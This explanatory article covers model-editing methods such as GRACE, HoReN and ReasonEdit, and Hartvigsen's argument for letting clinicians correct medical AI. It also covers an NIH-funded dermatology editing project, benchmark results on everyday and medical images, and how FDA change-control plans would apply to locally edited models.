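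After 10,000 single edits to Qwen3-8B, using invented facts from CounterFact, the new method still got 91% of the edits right. The model's score on a test of general knowledge was 70.5%, against 72.5% after the first 1,000 edits. But the edits carried over to only 49% of rewordings, and locality was just 9%. The test itself may partly explain the low locality score, since in a table from *BetaEdit* (2026), a smaller Qwen3 model scored only about 14% or 15% on what appears to be the same measure before any editing. On real questions from zsRE, the new method did better, with 84.5% on rewordings and 37% on locality.

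The other notable advance, *HoReN* (Fang, Xie and Ran, 2026), keeps GRACE's codebook but changes how the editor matches a question to a stored key. In the paper's tests on zsRE, GRACE usually answered the edited questions correctly but carried the correction over to only 1% to 6% of rewordings. GRACE did better, though still poorly, in the *LadderEdit* test, so the results clearly depend on the test setup.

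Fang and colleagues blame GRACE's measure of distance. An embedding's direction seems to carry its meaning, while its length varies with details such as wording, so HoReN scales every embedding to the same length and compares only directions. In a test with 1,000 edits, this raised the score on rewordings from .07 to .33. HoReN also moves each new question's embedding slightly toward the stored keys it most resembles before looking for a match. A reworded question's embedding is clearly closest to one key and moves toward it, while an unrelated question's embedding is about equally far from all the keys and hardly moves. This raised the score to .93. The step has to be small, because repeating it would eventually pull unrelated questions toward a stored correction too.

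On zsRE, HoReN scored above .89 on edits, rewordings and unrelated questions through 50,000 edits, ten times as many as Hartvigsen and colleagues had tried with GRACE. WikiBigEdit is harder because the questions that should stay unaffected share subjects and relations with the edited facts. HoReN scored about .76 on rewordings there and between .63 and .68 on locality, in runs that stopped at 3,000 edits, less than 1% of the collection. These results show that a codebook can work much better than GRACE's did, but not yet that it can match retrieval over half a million facts.

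Fang and colleagues leave reasoning across several edits to future work. HoReN treats each edit as independent of the others, so a model corrected about the latest pandemic would presumably still give the wrong answer when asked about the second-to-last one.

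## His case for letting clinicians correct their own models

Hartvigsen objects to leaving a model's developers to decide which of its mistakes to correct, a problem that would remain even if retraining cost nothing. In the abstract of his February 2026 talk, he writes that expert users are the most likely to find a model's errors, yet developers typically leave them out of building and maintaining it. He then raises the cost of retraining as a separate complaint, beginning with "Even worse". His ultimate aim is for expert users to "gain ownership over their models".

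He also told the University of Virginia School of Data Science that people who might use an AI's output "deserve the right to provide feedback about the AI" and should be able to trust that their feedback improves it, both for their own needs and for the health system's. Those needs can conflict. For example, a dermatologist might want a model to flag every doubtful mole, but the hospital would have to staff the extra biopsies.

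The arguments about cost and agency support different arrangements. If cost were the only problem, the vendor's engineers could make all the edits without clinicians. Agency doesn't strictly require editing either. A vendor that retrained its model every month on clinicians' reports, and told them what it did with each one, would arguably respect a right to give feedback. But it would not give them ownership, because it could still refuse a correction. Editing also lets a clinician see immediately whether the correction worked.

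Hartvigsen calls the approach "participatory AI". According to AI Exchange @ UVA (2025), a university newsletter summarizing an interview with him, this means experts and end users shape and correct models instead of having tools pushed onto them. The newsletter also reports that in his research, scores on variants of the US medical licensing exam did not predict clinical usefulness. If so, developers' tests probably miss faults that clinicians will run into.

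But experts can miss many errors even if they are the people most likely to find them. *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026) reports both effects. A physician who has accepted a wrong answer won't correct it, so physicians will mostly correct errors they would have overruled anyway. Those corrections would still help the next user, who may know less.

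Some errors are also hard to spot or to fix one at a time. *How Medical VLMs Underutilize Their Vision Encoders* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers hid the main skin lesion in 200 images and checked whether a medical model would decline to give a diagnosis. It declined in only 12% of cases and otherwise defaulted to basal cell carcinoma, a common skin cancer. It also tended to justify that diagnosis with generic explanations, which could easily reassure a busy reader. A general instruction to describe the visible features before deciding raised the share of cases it declined to 72%, whereas correcting its answer for any single image would have left the habit in place.

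### The dermatology project

In September 2025, the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) awarded $1 million to a project called "A Model Editing Framework for Participatory Multimodal AI in Dermatology". Multimodal models work with several kinds of data, such as images and text. Hartvigsen's partners are Ahmed Alaa of the University of California, Berkeley, and Roxana Daneshjou of the Stanford School of Medicine.

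The university presents the award as Hartvigsen's, but NIH's *Advancing Health Research through Multimodal AI* lists Berkeley as the lead institution, with Virginia, Stanford and the University of California, San Francisco, as sub-awardees. NIH funds this program through a more flexible kind of agreement than a formal grant, and can expand or discontinue the award depending on performance, funding and its own needs. Hartvigsen has said that NIH may renew the award for another year.

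GrantEngine, a grant-writing website, carries the abstract of award 1OT2OD038079-01. In it, the team proposes that dermatologists correct models throughout their use by giving instructions in ordinary language. The project is to deliver:

- algorithms for editing multimodal models, which the abstract calls the first of their kind;
- DermaCLIP, an editable model for skin disease, as a proof of concept;
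- Multi-Skin, a public dataset that combines several kinds of dermatological data;
- a pilot study of the whole approach.

The claim to be first was already out of date when the project began. Earlier in 2025, Guo and colleagues, including Hartvigsen, had published BalancEdit, an editor for models that take images. They compared it with other editors that researchers had adapted for the same purpose.

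Hartvigsen chose dermatology because it has been central to medical AI for years and its problems resemble those in the rest of medicine. Dermatologists combine photographs, magnified images of the skin, pathology results and written notes. According to the abstract, models trained on only one of these often learn misleading correlations, and training data are scarce for some groups of patients. The team worries that multimodal models could make such errors and biases worse.

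Editing can only partly solve the problem of missing groups, because a correction comes after the model has made a mistake, possibly about a real patient. A clinic that rarely sees patients with dark skin will also rarely correct the model's errors on them. In HCPLive's *What Dermatologists Can Do to Make AI More Equitable* (2026), Daneshjou calls for equity testing during development, not only after launch, and for a more diverse group of developers.

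As of early December 2026, the partners do not appear to have published DermaCLIP, Multi-Skin or any results from the pilot study. The main result so far is ReasonEdit, which Qiu and colleagues, including all three partners, presented at ICML in 2026. They acknowledge the NIH award in the paper.

### How ReasonEdit works

ReasonEdit is for vision-language models, which take an image and a question and answer in text. Its main novelty is that users explain why an answer is right. One example in the paper is a photograph of a woman carrying a stick on her shoulder, with the question of what the stick is made of. The process has four steps:

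1. **Correct.** The user gives the right answer, "bamboo", and a list of reasons, such as "The stick appears firm but flexible."
2. **Find the evidence.** Each reason needs a matching piece of the image. A dermatologist could crop a lesion to support the statement that its shape is irregular. If the user crops nothing, the system cuts the image into patches of several sizes and asks the model whether each one shows what the reason describes. It keeps the best match overall and the best among the smallest patches.
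3. **Store.** The system files the answer under an embedding of the whole image and the question. It files each reason under an embedding of that reason and its patch. Entries that almost coincide merge into one, which cuts memory use to about 80% of what it would otherwise be.
4. **Retrieve.** For a new question, the system looks for the nearest stored entries. If even the closest is too far away, the model answers as usual. Otherwise the system takes the five nearest entries and places their sentences before the question.

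The automatic version of step 2 has a weakness, since it relies on the model that misread the image to find the evidence. On a standard measure of similarity, the patches it chose matched their reasons about as well as whole photographs match their captions. That is reassuring for everyday pictures, but a model that cannot recognize an irregular border will probably have trouble finding one.

Much of the design concerns what counts as near. Qiu and colleagues found that a model's vision layers tend to group inputs by image, even when the questions differ, while its language layers group them by question, even when the images differ. Either tendency brings up the wrong corrections. They therefore join two embeddings end to end:

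E(i, t) = [E_vision(i, t); w · E_text(t)]

Here, i is the image and t is the text. E_vision comes from one of the model's vision layers, and E_text comes from a separate model built to compare sentences. The weight w sets how much the text counts.

To choose the layer and the weight, the team borrowed a measure from network science called modularity. It treats each image-text pair as a point in a network and checks whether points in the same group are more alike than chance would predict:

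Q = (1/2m) Σ (Aᵤᵥ − aᵤaᵥ/2m), summed over pairs u, v in the same group

Aᵤᵥ is the similarity of two points, aᵤ is the total similarity of u to all the others, and m is the total similarity over the network. The team computed Q once with the points grouped by image and once with them grouped by text, then chose the w that best balanced the two scores. They chose the layer that best kept each pair close to slightly altered copies of itself. This replaces some of the trial and error that GRACE needed to choose a layer.

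### What the tests found

Qiu and colleagues tested ReasonEdit on four models with four to eight billion weights, using questions from two public datasets, FVQA and A-OKVQA. The edits corrected real errors the models had made. The table gives the share of correct answers for one model, LLaVA-1.5-7B, after corrections to its 811 errors on FVQA. IKE is another method that puts stored facts into the prompt.

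| | Unedited | GRACE | IKE | ReasonEdit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corrected questions | .00 | .98 | .87 | 1.00 |
| Reworded questions | .17 | .69 | .80 | .97 |
| Similar images | .52 | .92 | .86 | .95 |
| Same overlooked facts in a new scene | .45 | .54 | .87 | .97 |
| Questions about the reasons | .76 | .76 | .79 | .87 |
| Unrelated questions, previously right | 1.00 | .99 | .59 | .91 |

ReasonEdit was much better than GRACE at carrying a correction over to reworded questions, scoring .97 against .69. But it also spoiled about 9% of the unrelated answers that had been right, compared with about 1% for GRACE. Half of the unrelated questions resembled the edits in wording, which made the test demanding, but a clinic would still want to know which answers had changed.

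Human reasoning accounts for little of the gain on reworded questions. When the team stored only the answers in a separate test on LLaVA, the model still got 96% of reworded questions right, compared with 80% when they stored only the reasons. The reasons did help elsewhere, raising the score from .65 to .87 on questions about the reasons themselves and from .72 to .82 on new scenes. This suggests that a dermatologist may be able to fix a recurring question just by giving the right answer, and that writing out the reasons is worth the time mainly when other cases depend on the same facts.

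ReasonEdit also held up over more than 5,000 edits made one after another, while BalancEdit and the methods that change weights got worse.

Qiu and colleagues acknowledge three limits. Searching the store takes more computation as it grows, the retrieved sentences are not always relevant, and users' reasoning may be wrong. To test the last limit, they replaced up to half of the reasons with random, irrelevant sentences. On LLaVA, this lowered the score on new scenes only from .98 to .93. But they did not test plausible mistakes by a confident specialist, which are more dangerous because they are harder to ignore than random sentences. One of the stated reasons in the bamboo example contains a small mistake of this kind, calling bamboo a type of wood when botanically it is a grass.

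The results also don't show any clinical benefit. The paper opens with a dermatology example, but both datasets consist of general images. The reasons came with the datasets, not from users who had noticed an error and explained it. Some of the test images were AI-generated, and Qwen3-VL-8B, one of the four models tested, checked whether they matched their descriptions.

### Editing models for medical images

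The best available test on medical images comes from outside Hartvigsen's group and does not include ReasonEdit. Zhu and colleagues, at the University of Michigan, built a collection of 16,276 questions covering nine parts of the body and four types of imaging. They edited six models with GRACE, BalancEdit, LoRA (the low-compute form of finetuning) and MEND.

No method did best on every measure. On LLaVA-Med, a medical model, BalancEdit fixed 60% of the errors when it made the edits in sequence, and GRACE fixed 33%. LoRA fixed 96% but spoiled nearly all the correct answers to other questions about the same image. GRACE's 33% is far below the 98% that Qiu and colleagues measured on everyday images. The scoring probably explains part of the gap, because Zhu and colleagues had the models write answers freely, while Qiu and colleagues had them choose from a list.

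One failure shows why medical models are difficult to edit. Zhu and colleagues used BalancEdit to correct a model that had misread a scan showing consolidation, an area of lung filled with fluid or other material. Three months later, the same patient's scan was healthy. The unedited model had read it correctly, but the edited one reported consolidation again. BalancEdit presumably applied the correction to both scans because they came from the same patient and were so similar. In another case, a correction about a single brain lesion failed once the patient had a second one.

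Zhu and colleagues trace such failures to the models' embeddings, which place medical images and questions in a narrow region. Even questions about different body parts end up close together, so an edit easily affects the wrong cases. ReasonEdit's combined embedding might separate them better, but its developers chose the layers and weights using everyday photographs.

Hartvigsen also seems to have published no clinical measurements of drift in his work on editing. Drift is plausible in medicine, where hospitals buy new scanners and revise their protocols, but the argument about agency does not depend on such evidence, since it applies to any error a clinician finds.

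### Who checks an edited model?

If 200 clinics each edit their own copy of a model, there are soon 200 different models, and a test of one is weak evidence about the others. This is a serious objection to local editing. It is also a regulatory issue in the United States, where the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) generally requires a new submission when a change could significantly affect the safety or effectiveness of a medical device, including software that counts as one.

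Under FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), a manufacturer can have planned changes approved in advance and then make them without further submissions. The plan describes the changes, the methods for developing and testing them, and their likely benefits and risks.

The December 2024 version of FDA's nonbinding guidance allows "local adaptations" to a particular clinic or patient, provided the plan describes the local conditions that justify them. FDA will also consider automatic updates, and suggests that manufacturers set boundaries for them. According to the law firm Ballard Spahr (2025), plans under the current version must still specify whether changes are global or local, and a change outside the plan needs a new submission.

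The requirement that changes be specific and few is harder to meet. A manufacturer can't list a dermatologist's corrections in advance, because they respond to errors nobody foresaw. The manufacturer could perhaps describe the editing procedure instead. After each edit, the software might rerun a fixed set of cases and withdraw the edit if too many answers changed. That would catch much of the damage to unrelated answers, but it couldn't establish that the correction itself was right. FDA probably wouldn't accept "whatever a dermatologist corrects" as a specific change.

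Hartvigsen does not appear to have answered this objection in print. ReasonEdit could help answer it because, unlike GRACE, it stores corrections as sentences that a reviewer can read. A hospital could have a second dermatologist approve each sentence before it takes effect, and FDA already recommends that manufacturers tell users about changes, for instance through a version history. But this review would slow down corrections. It would also limit the ownership Hartvigsen wants for clinicians, since FDA's plans make the manufacturer responsible for every change they cover.
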